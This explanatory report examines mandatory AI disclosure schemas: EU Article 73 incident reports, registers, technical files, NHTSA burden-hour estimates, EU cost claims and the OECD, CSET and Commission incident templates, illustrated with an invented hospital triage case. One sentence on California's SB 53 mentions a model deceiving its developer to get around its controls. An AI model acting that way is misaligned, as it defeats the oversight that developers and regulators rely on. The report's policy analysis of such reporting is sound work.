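# Reporting burden and oversight visibility in mandatory AI disclosure forms

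## What is an AI disclosure schema, and what can a regulator see through it?

An AI disclosure schema sets out who is legally required to report on an AI system or model, what event triggers the report, which fields it contains, when it is due and who receives it. A statute usually contains only a general duty, such as reporting serious accidents, which officials must then turn into a form. AI companies had few such duties until recently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted compulsory incident reports for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks and go into many products) by July 2025. California and New York have since passed similar laws. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have decades of experience with similar forms.

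A field is a single item on a form, filled in with free text, a number or a choice from a list. Some fields are compulsory, some are optional, and some appear only after a particular answer, so the number of fields on a form can be hard to state. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, counts required fields and total fields separately and gives a range when some fields are conditional.

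A trigger is the condition that makes a report due, which can be a harm or a kind of behaviour. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the triggers in the two main laws. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which requires harm that has already happened, such as a death. California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incident", which also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

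Reporting burden is the time and money that those subject to the duty spend on complying. US agencies estimate part of it in burden hours, the number of responses multiplied by the hours per response. A wider duty also adds work for authorities, whose staff have more reports to read. Oversight visibility is what a regulator, or the public, can find out from the reports. More burden does not reliably increase visibility. Filling in the software version may take a minute and be enough to establish what caused an accident. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance can produce long answers that contain little useful information.

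### Four kinds of disclosure

An incident report describes one event. The European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the EU rule on these reports, which applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the act subjects to its strictest product rules, such as hiring or credit scoring. The provider (the company that supplies the system) submits the report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must notify the Commission. The article does not require anyone to publish the report.

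An entry in a register describes a product or its use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Article 71* makes most entries in the EU database public and machine-readable. Its *Article 49* places entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

The technical file is far longer, and normally nobody outside the company reads it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, including the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and its interactions with other software. The provider keeps the file "at the disposal of" national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

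Developers of the most capable models also write safety or transparency reports, which describe how the company manages risk across its models. The version in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the Safety and Security Framework. It must state, among other things, who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently assuring risks (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, while signatories of the EU code submit theirs to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where managing the risk calls for one.

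A single field can link these documents. The Commission's draft incident form has a space for the system's number in the EU database, so an official can trace an accident to the register entry, and from there to the company that holds the file.

### Purposes and the fields they need

Forms differ partly because their designers disagree about what a report is for, and a form that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether reports should support causal analysis, flag cases for someone else to investigate, or reveal patterns across many cases.

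| Purpose | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding cases to investigate | Company, product, place, date, type of harm and a contact, all quickly |
| Finding causes | Sequence of events, logs, recent software changes, what the human users did, which safeguards failed |
| Computing rates | A complete count of events, and the amount of use they arose from, such as patients ranked or miles driven |
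| Comparing companies | Named companies, with the same definitions, thresholds and measure of use for all, and some account of how hard each one's conditions were |
| Informing the public | A named product and a plain account of the event, in a form that the authority may publish |

A root-cause analysis takes longer than two days, so the AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. On the Commission's draft form, the first report needs only a short account of what went wrong and the likely cause. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, want more detail at the outset. The OECD's framework lists specific causes to choose from, including overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. CSET proposes standard components, including technical data and the circumstances of the incident, so that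 authorities collect the same information each time.

Frank reports are hard to obtain because they set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those same facts. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems built both for learning and for holding companies to account are rare, because the two goals require opposite designs. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity to people who file reports. Anonymity also reduces visibility, because nobody can use reports without names to compare airlines.

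The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a single report four aims: early warning, accountability, corrective action and public trust. Judging by other industries, such a report will probably serve some of these aims much better than others.

### A worked example: the hospital triage system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients in emergency departments by urgency. Forty hospitals in several EU countries use it, and ten of them have bought an edition that also suggests a diagnosis. In January 2028 the company ships an update, and the software starts ranking some older patients with infections too low. Within six months it misranks 1,000 people. Of these, 816 are unharmed, 176 suffer minor, temporary harm, such as a few hours of avoidable pain, and eight suffer serious harm, including one who dies.

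The case is invented, but its proportions follow a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The date is also deliberate, because two of the duties start at different times. The duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), but the duty to keep a technical file for a system like this one starts only on 2 December 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 18*).

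The act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission gives the example of a system that prioritises emergency patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis, and thirty of the hospitals use such a system. The edition that suggests a diagnosis would normally count as a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 limits AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights. If the errors are evenly spread, 250 misrankings and two of the serious injuries would therefore not appear in AI Act reports. The company would still have to report those two injuries under the medical-device rules, but an official who counts AI Act reports would not find them.

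The boundary can also exclude an entire tool. The Commission places software that only transcribes emergency calls outside the high-risk category because the software does not evaluate or classify them. But a word missing from the transcript could still lead a person to give a caller the wrong priority.

Of the 750 remaining misrankings, 744 caused minor harm or none, so they don't need individual reports. The other six look reportable. The draft guidance describes nearly the same case, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would have been easy to identify. Under the guidance, a condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer counts as serious harm. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten if someone has died.

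But an injury is reported only if somebody suspects the software. If hospital staff connect four of the six injuries with the ranking and treat the other two as ordinary late diagnoses, the company files four reports. Automated monitoring might not have done better. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

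The 744 might in principle still be reportable as a group, since a system that ranks older patients too low may infringe their right to equal treatment. But the draft guidance limits such reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and no single hospital can see the scale. The company could if it compared results by age across all its customers, but it has little reason to do so before someone complains.

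The Commission defends a high threshold on the grounds that a lower one would send authorities information that requires no action. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly wants near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to be reported mostly through voluntary channels. CSET's researchers would make reporting them compulsory. Their case is stronger where, as here, each event looks trivial and only the total is alarming, but weaker where staff would have to investigate every odd output to learn whether it was an event at all.

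Suppose the form has fields for the product, the hospital, the date, the harm and a short account of what went wrong, but none for the software version or the number of patients ranked. The four reports may go to four national authorities, each of which passes its report to the Commission. A Commission official can then see four late treatments involving one product, but cannot tell that all four followed the January update, or whether four is a lot for the number of patients ranked. The Commission's actual draft form does have a field for software versions. An official who became suspicious could also demand the technical file, which should show what changed between versions, but four short accounts of late treatment may not raise suspicion.

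Vague fields lose information too. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's draft asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it. One company might enter the day it repaired the software, and another the day the last patient recovered.

Patients and journalists have no right under Article 73 to see the four reports. They can look up the product in the EU database, where the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists thirteen items for a high-risk system, including its trade name, its purpose, a brief description of how it works and the countries where it is on sale. None of the thirteen covers incidents, so the public record may contain only a product description even after 1,000 misrankings and a death. The status field would show a recall, but the entry wouldn't change if the product were quietly repaired. Patients also can't always find out whether their own hospital uses the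 software, because only public bodies must register their use of such systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database.

### Types of information loss

From here on, "information loss" means that after a change to the schema, readers of the reports can no longer answer a question they could answer before. It takes five forms.

The authority doesn't see an event if it receives no report of it, as with the 744 lesser misrankings and the two injuries that nobody traced to the software. A narrower definition or a higher trigger leaves more events unreported. The missing information is hard to recover later because a company may never record an event it has no duty to report.

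A regulator may know that something happened but not why, as when it receives four reports that don't give a software version. This loss is sometimes reversible, because an investigator can still ask for the missing detail if the company has it and must keep it.

A regulator cannot compute a rate from reports that count events but omit the amount of use. Four injuries among 20,000 patients is a rate 100 times higher than four among two million. The regulator also needs to know whether a missing report means that nothing happened or that an event went unreported. Nil reports, which state that nothing reportable happened in the period, are meant to make that distinction.

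The time series breaks when the form or its trigger changes so much that figures from before and after can't be compared. Suppose the EU raised the threshold for injuries from a longer hospital stay to permanent damage. Reports on the triage software might fall from four to one, and the software would look safer without having improved. If the old form recorded how severe each injury was, an analyst could rebuild part of the series by applying the new threshold to the old reports. The analyst could not apply the old threshold to the years after the change, because companies would no longer be reporting the less severe injuries.

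Outsiders cannot check a company's claim about its own safety if they have nothing to compare it with. If the triage company announced that its software misranks fewer than one patient in 100,000, a reader of the public register could not confirm or refute it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends public support for independent incident databases, partly so that they can cross-check what industry reports. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that such databases contain only what has become public or been volunteered, and a late diagnosis in a busy emergency department rarely makes the news. Official records from several kinds of reporter work better. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife that Wei and Heim describe, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US regulator's database and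 added details to another 7% that also came from other sources.

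## How is reporting burden estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, US agencies must estimate how much work a form will cause before they can require anyone to fill it in. An agency publishes a description of the form with an estimate of its burden hours, and takes public comments for 60 days. It must ask commenters whether it needs the information and can make practical use of it, whether the burden estimate is accurate, how to improve the information, and how to reduce the work. These four questions appear in a notice on crash reports in the Federal Register (2026). The agency then sends its request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, and the public has another 30 days to comment.

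Each form that OMB approves carries a control number, and an agency can't punish anyone for ignoring a federal form without a valid one. OMB can act quickly when an agency asks it to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, requested emergency approval for its automated-vehicle crash reports on 29 June 2021 (NHTSA, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, 2021). OMB granted it the next day, for six months. Longer approvals for this form last three years, after which NHTSA has to estimate the burden again.

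### The 2026 estimate for crash reports

The crash reports cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions (as in a robotaxi), and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA expected 110 companies to send 9,574 reports a year. It allowed two hours for each report: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer.

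| Type of report | Companies | Reports per company | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, first report within five days | 43 | 86 | 7,396 |
| Driver assistance, update | 43 | 8 | 688 |
| Automated driving, first report within five days | 67 | 42 | 5,628 |
| Automated driving, update | 67 | 2 | 268 |
| Automated driving, monthly report of a less serious crash | 67 | 39 | 5,226 |
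| Setting up accounts for new companies | 4 | – | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **19,208** |

Each row except the account set-up multiplies the number of companies by the number of reports per company and by two hours. Doubling 9,574 gives 19,148 hours, 60 short of the total. Two of the 60 hours are for new accounts, and the other 58 come from rounding the number of reports per company.

The agency converted hours into dollars using wages near the top of each occupation. An engineer at the 75th percentile in vehicle manufacturing earns $65.81 an hour. Wages make up 70.2% of what US private employers spend on an employee, so the engineer costs the company $93.75 an hour. Averaging the hourly costs of the four occupations, weighted by their minutes, gives $126.29 an hour, or about $253 a report. The total is $2,425,778 a year, around $22,000 per company. This total relies partly on a guess, because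 the official statistics give no exact wage at or above $115 an hour. The agency used $115 for the lawyers and computer managers, who may earn more.

The result depends almost entirely on the two-hour figure. The Texas Department of Transportation and the carmakers' association both raised concerns about the burden estimates, but NHTSA kept them, answering that it had reviewed thousands of reports since 2021 and that many contained straightforward information. However, officials can't tell from a finished report how long the company took to gather the information. The estimate also allows two hours for an update, which might change only one field.

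In its request to OMB, NHTSA also gives a different figure. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) includes the wording that companies will see on the form, in which the agency estimates the time at about 30 minutes. That may cover only the typing. At 30 minutes per report, though, the annual burden would be 4,787 hours, a quarter of the official total.

### Why the fall from 31,319 hours does not measure relief

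The new estimate is 39% lower than the previous one of 31,319 hours. NHTSA calls this a substantial reduction and links it to its 2025 changes to the reporting rules, which dropped some crashes, fields and deadlines. But most of the reduction has another explanation, which goes back to a dispute in 2021.

NHTSA's first estimate, in June 2021, was 12,539 hours. That September it proposed two hours for a first report, the same figure it uses now. Auto Innovators (2021), the carmakers' association, objected that the agency had overlooked several sources of burden. It suggested eight hours for a report due within one day and 20 hours for the update due within ten. The Self-Driving Coalition, which represented developers of automated vehicles, gave ranges of five to 12 hours and three to 24 hours, respectively. Because it had no better data, NHTSA adopted figures from these comments, although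 it thought they might represent the high end rather than the average. This brought the estimate to 31,319 hours.

In 2021 the agency expected 1,575 crash reports and updates a year, at an average of 16.6 hours each. In 2026 it expected six times as many, at two hours each. The estimated total fell despite the extra reports because the agency lowered its estimate of the time each one takes. If it had kept the 2021 hours for each type of report, the 2026 total would have been about 150,000 hours, worth roughly $19 million. The agency may well have been right to lower the hours, since the trade associations had a reason to give high figures and companies get faster with practice. But it cites no study that timed people at work for either figure.

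NHTSA attributes only 5,639 hours of the fall to categories of work that it eliminated. It doesn't itemise them, but four lines of the 2021 estimate add up to exactly that number: 4,800 hours for screening incoming information, 264 for nil reports, and 375 and 200 for monthly updates on the two kinds of technology. If NHTSA meant these lines, only the nil reports were a duty that disappeared completely. Companies still have to send updates, for which the new estimate allows 956 hours, and carmakers still have to work out which crashes meet the triggers.

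Auto Innovators had claimed that a nil report took 20 hours. NHTSA rejected this and allowed 15 minutes, but it accepted that companies might spend extra time checking for reportable crashes. It had no figure for that extra time, so it reused the 20 hours. At 20 hours a month for each of 20 companies, this produced the 4,800 hours a year. So 85% of the saving from "eliminated" categories probably comes from one association's estimate for a different task.

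That leaves 6,472 hours, which NHTSA attributes to narrower duties, experience and better estimation. Only the narrower duties count as relief, because companies would have gained the experience under the old rules too, and a better estimate doesn't change the amount of work. To measure relief, the agency would have to compare the hours that one year's crashes would require under the old and new rules. The savings might be considerable, since companies no longer have to file a report within a day and replace it within ten, but their size can't be determined from the published totals. Elsewhere in the same request, NHTSA gives the decrease as 30,220.5 hours, although its two totals differ by 12,111.

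### The EU's standard cost model and the AI Act

The EU's counterpart is the standard cost model, which originated in the Netherlands. Officials estimate the hours a duty takes and multiply them by an hourly labour cost, the number of companies and how often each must comply. They exclude the cost of anything the companies would have done anyway. The results now count towards a political target. The Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a think tank's critique of the current round of cuts.

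The main cost estimate for the AI Act comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, for which it also commissioned an outside study. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the central figures. A company that supplies a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000, and some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimated total across the EU was €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

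Those totals assume that companies can follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications for complying with the act. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Commission staff also conceded that no reliable calculation of actual costs existed, because most of the act did not yet apply. Niestadt (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the staff now thought several of the 2021 figures could be too low.

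In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the act and claimed savings for five of the changes. The figures below apply to that proposal, not the law adopted in 2026.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Claimed saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
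| Simplify documentation for mid-sized companies | 25% of €8,000 × 1,250 companies | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| Move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimates total savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Niestadt gives a figure of up to €429.5 million, which matches the Commission's upper figure without the savings for public authorities. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the wider package, which also covers data and cybersecurity law.

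Between half and three quarters of the AI Act total comes from a training duty that requires no reporting. The two changes that directly reduce what companies document or register account for less than 1% of the total.

The €1,000 for training is a judgement by Commission staff. In a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the act early, 36% put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year. The staff chose a much lower average because large companies dominated the survey and many companies train their employees anyway. Those are sensible reasons for a lower figure, but they don't determine whether it should be €1,000, €300 or €3,000.

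The 34% comes from the same survey, which had 44 responses. Of the companies that answered the question, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20–50%. Those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered. The staff document doesn't show how it reached 34%. One calculation that gives 34% uses 80%, 65% and 35% as the three values and counts everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out would give 57%, and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. The Commission also lists the saving as annual, although it would end once the standards were ready.

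Registration is the smallest item for companies and the one that matters most for oversight. Under the original act, a provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because the system does only preparatory work, must still enter it in the EU database. Commission staff allowed 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per company. They estimated the number of companies by starting with the 222,750 that use AI and assuming that a third also develop it, that 10% of those have high-risk products and that 20% of those could claim the exemption. They treated the result as a maximum, but the 222,750 excludes companies with fewer than ten employees, and so leaves out the smallest start-ups. The estimate also counts the €100 every year, although the staff describe the provider's own registration as a one-off task.

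A full impact assessment might have exposed these weaknesses, but the Commission did not do one. It argued in its proposal that the amendments were technical and that there were no options worth comparing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected that argument for the whole digital package. For registration, at least, the Commission could have kept the entry, shortened it, or had companies notify authorities without publishing anything. Niestadt reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wanted providers to register such decisions or notify national authorities of them where necessary.

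### What the estimates leave out

Legal exposure hardly appears in these figures. A report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer observed, and companies have reason to check every sentence before they send it. NHTSA publishes most of the crash data every month, yet its estimate includes 20 minutes of a lawyer's time per report. The estimate also puts all non-labour costs at zero. The carmakers' association had pointed to spending on hardware and software in 2021 but didn't give enough detail for a calculation, so NHTSA kept the figure at zero until it had more information.

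The EU's estimate for cybersecurity incident reports has a similar gap, because it leaves out IT tools and outside lawyers. Commission staff assumed that each report takes 12 hours and costs about €440, including the work of deciding whether the incident is reportable and under which laws. Small and medium-sized companies that the Commission consulted, counting costs like tools and lawyers, put the figure at €500 to €35,000 per report.

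A company may also have to report one event several times. NHTSA acknowledges that some states have rules that duplicate or add to its own, but its burden hours cover only the federal form. The Commission did try to estimate the cost of overlap, because it wants companies to report cyber incidents through a single portal. Its staff estimated that at least 160,000 organisations fall under two or more of the relevant laws, and assumed that the portal would halve the cost of each report. For the 1,340 reports that authorities received in 2024, that would save €294,800 a year. If organisations reported all of the 188,800 incidents that the staff believe occur, the saving would be €41.5 million, or 140 times as much, but much of it would come from reports that nobody currently files.

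The US documents estimate officials' reading time separately from the 19,208 hours. NHTSA expects to spend 15 minutes each on three quarters of the reports and two hours each on the rest, which comes to 6,582 hours and about $708,000 a year before any investigation begins. That is about one hour of reading for every three hours companies spend on reporting. Someone who wants fewer reports could fairly cite those hours, because reading about minor collisions leaves officials less time for serious ones.

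The largest omission from burden estimates is the value of the information. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to consider whether information will be useful, but they have to quantify only the burden. NHTSA rejected requests to collect reports of near misses partly because they would increase the burden, but it did not estimate by how much. It also declined to collect total mileage, which a regulator needs to compute crash rates, and noted that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. A company would then still have to supply the figure, but the hours would not count towards this form's burden estimate.

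The Jacques Delors Centre makes the same criticism of the EU estimates. The Commission's guidelines tell officials to consider indirect costs and benefits too, so that "cost savings do not reduce regulatory benefits", but the staff document covers little except savings. Ending registration for exempt systems could make the act harder to enforce and leave authorities and consumers to find the same information at their own expense. At the Commission's figure of €60,000 per official, employing about two and a half more officials across the 27 countries would cancel the €148,500 saving.

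The same arithmetic applies to a single field. If the triage company spends a minute entering its software version, that minute costs 67 cents at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. If officials deleted the field, they could count 67 cents per report as a saving, but their calculation would omit what investigators could no longer find out.

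## How are the fields of an AI incident report chosen?

Designers of AI incident reports have mostly borrowed fields from older databases and forms, then used their judgement to shorten the list. The OECD explains its choices most fully, but its paper contains no estimate of how long any field takes to fill in.

The main templates date from 2025. CSET published a list of key components in January, and the OECD published a common reporting framework in March. The European Commission released a draft form for high-risk systems in September and a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk in November. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale.

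### Where the fields came from

Voluntary databases of AI incidents existed before the reporting laws. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database (AIID) or to AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* lists both among the main databases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIID covers alleged harm and near harm, while AIAAIC covers publicly known events that caused or might have caused harm. AIID hosts several schemes for labelling its entries. One by CSET has 70 items, and another has 18 items covering what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

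For the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible items from AIID and three OECD projects: a monitor of AI incidents in the news, a portal for product recalls and a scheme for classifying AI systems. They did not use AIAAIC. The final framework has 29 items. They kept ten because these appeared in at least three of the four sources, and added the other 19 because they judged them necessary for a full picture. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's website, says that feedback from policymakers and AI experts also influenced the selection.

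Technical items were the most likely to be cut. Nine of the 14 candidates for basic details, such as title and date, were kept, but only four of the 25 about training data and models. Most of the technical candidates probably came from the classification scheme, which has 20 items on data and models, so few of them could appear in three of the four sources. Leaving out most technical items suits a form that anyone can use, because a patient or a journalist can't describe a model's training data. The company that built the model can provide such details, and Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want to ask people with "privileged access" for more about causes and remedies.

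Dixon and Frase (2025) drew CSET's list in *AI Incidents* from existing AI databases and from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. They wanted components that were easy to use in any sector, adaptable to new kinds of AI, and useful to policymakers and researchers. Their nine components include the system card, model card and datasheet, which are standard descriptions of a system, its model and its data. A company that already has these can attach them in minutes. The list also includes an ethical impact assessment, which could take longer than the rest of the report and so fits poorly with the aim of ease.

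The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems seems to be based on a form for physical products. The form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for a lot number, a catalogue number and a "manufacturer awareness date", although the AI Act's term is "provider". The draft guidance also took its examples of serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. The form has 47 fields for names and contact details and nine for identifying the AI system. These proportions suggest that it was designed mainly to find the right company and product, although a company would leave many of the 47 fields blank and an address takes seconds to enter.

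The fields of the template for general-purpose models instead follow the EU's Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists nine items, including what the company thinks the authorities should do.

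### The templates compared

| | OECD | CSET | Commission, high-risk systems (draft) | Commission, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 items, 7 compulsory | 9 components, all compulsory for companies | Five sections, with no marking of compulsory fields | 9 items, 7 of them due in the first report |
| Dates | First known occurrence | Start and end | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start and end, or best estimates |
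| System | Name, version, task, degree of autonomy | System card, model card, datasheet | Name, EU database number, software version, serial number | The model and the evidence of its involvement |
| Causes | Six types to choose from, plus questions on data and model | Technical and other factors, listed separately | One text box at first, root causes in the final report | Chain of events at first, root causes later |
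| People harmed | Groups affected, with numbers of deaths and injuries | People affected, size of the exposed population | Estimated number of users affected | The victim or affected group |
| Events without harm | Included | Near misses included | Excluded | Only if connected with a serious incident |

Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD and CSET templates with the Commission's. They cite the Commission's general-purpose template, but the serial and database numbers they describe belong to its high-risk draft. The Commission's fields identify the exact product, which an authority needs to know to order a recall. CSET's documents would be more useful for explaining a failure. The OECD's questions about use and autonomy would help an analyst compare incidents in different settings.

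The time limits in EU law run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, so an official cannot tell from the OECD's single date whether a report arrived on time. The Commission's form includes the date of awareness, which lets an official check the deadline from the form alone.

The Commission's question about people covers only users. Nurses and doctors use the hospital triage software, but the people it harms are patients. A company could therefore defensibly answer that an incident in which a patient died affected no users.

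### Article 73 and the unfinished EU form

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but companies still seem to have only a draft form for it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) accompanied the draft guidance and form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. No final version of either document appears to have followed by December 2026, so the effect of the comments is unknown. The Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* included questions on the form and promised a summary of the answers.

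The draft guidance leaves blank part of its list of environmental harms and an example of how the medical-device exception works. It also postpones a full explanation of how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws.

The form has two boxes for disruption of critical infrastructure, but the European Commission would require fewer reports than these suggest. For AI systems that help run road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, it would require AI Act reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, because operators in those sectors already report disruptions under other EU laws. One of the Commission's examples of an infringement is a system that cuts power to poorer areas first. If the same system blacked out a city without infringing fundamental rights, the event would be missing from AI Act reports, as injuries from medical devices are.

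### Causes: at once or later

When the first report is due, a company often doesn't know why its system failed. Article 73 sets a limit of 15 days, which falls to ten after a death and to two after a "widespread infringement" or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A widespread infringement is a serious incident that also breaks EU law and harms people's shared interests in several countries. The draft guidance sets no deadline for completing an incomplete first report, though the form has a field for when the next report is expected.

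The Code of Practice has stricter rules for follow-up reports. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

An early explanation of the cause may be wrong and can still end up in a lawsuit, which is an argument for waiting to ask for one. But Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification, often before the company has finished investigating. If the box for causes contains only "under investigation", an official can't tell a faulty update at every hospital from a mistake at one hospital.

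The law firm act legal's commentary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, explains that the early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the company learns of it. Article 73 partly addresses this by requiring a company to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation. The draft guidance mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. The rule preserves evidence for an investigator but doesn't help the official who has to act within a week.

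A sensible compromise is to ask for the suspected cause at once and mark it as provisional. The general-purpose template comes close, since companies must describe the chain of events in the first report but can leave the root cause for later. However, act legal remarks that one would expect a clear field for the report's status, which implies that the template has none. Without one, an official could mistake a first guess for a finding. The high-risk draft avoids this confusion by offering five status options, from "initial" to "final (non-reportable incident)".

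### Free text or fixed categories

Officials can count multiple-choice answers directly, but they have to read free text before they can count it. Free text can, however, describe a failure that nobody foresaw when writing the answer options. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* illustrates the trade-off with two reports that US banks send to the Treasury's financial crime unit. The Currency Transaction Report covers large cash transactions in a rigid format and is easy to analyse. The Suspicious Activity Report combines fixed fields with open text, and a bank can add pages of background. CSET judged it harder to use but "much better at catching new problems and criminal activity".

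AI failures change quickly, which favours the second model. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Officials could keep updating the list, but each update would make earlier figures harder to compare with later ones. With free text, an analyst can sort old accounts into new categories. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Such models can do some of this work, but they cannot supply details that the company never wrote down.

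A fixed list of causes reminds people what to mention. A company asked only what went wrong may not think to add that nurses had stopped checking the software's rankings. If "overreliance" is one of the choices, somebody at the company has to consider it. But the company picks the label, and "human error" or "overreliance" puts the blame on the customer, so an official should read the answer as the company's account of the cause.

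Most templates mix the two methods. The Commission's high-risk draft uses a list for the type of harm and a single text box for what happened and why. Dixon and Frase suggest using both a list and a written description for the type of harm, and a list of possible technical causes, such as biased training data or a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. For causes, at least, a short list beside the text box seems better than either alone, since ticking a box adds little work for a company that has already had to think about the cause.

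### Compulsory or optional

The OECD framework's seven compulsory fields are the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, country, product name and company behind the product are optional. A report that omits these could still satisfy the framework, but it would identify the system only if the description or supporting material named it.

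This makes sense for reports from the public. Someone whose loan application was refused may have no idea which software the bank used, and if the form required the name, the whole report would be lost. The reasoning doesn't apply to a company with a legal duty to report, which knows what its product is called. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting authorities make more items compulsory. Dixon and Frase would have companies under a legal duty complete every component, while members of the public could use a shorter form covering the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

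A blank optional field is also ambiguous, since the company may not know the answer, the question may not apply or the company may prefer not to say. The Code of Practice requires signatories to record in the report which information they don't yet have. This takes almost no effort and lets an official ask for the missing items later.

### Near misses

Dixon and Frase argue that near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. The fault is the same as in a collision, and a regulator who hears of it can act before anyone is hurt. Near misses can also show which safeguards worked. Dixon and Frase would make reporting voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event. The OECD framework accepts both near misses and hazards, since "hazard" and "serious hazard"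 are choices on its severity scale.

By contrast, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked to remove a duty to track, document and report near misses. It argued that the scope was unclear, that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that companies need their limited resources to respond to real incidents.

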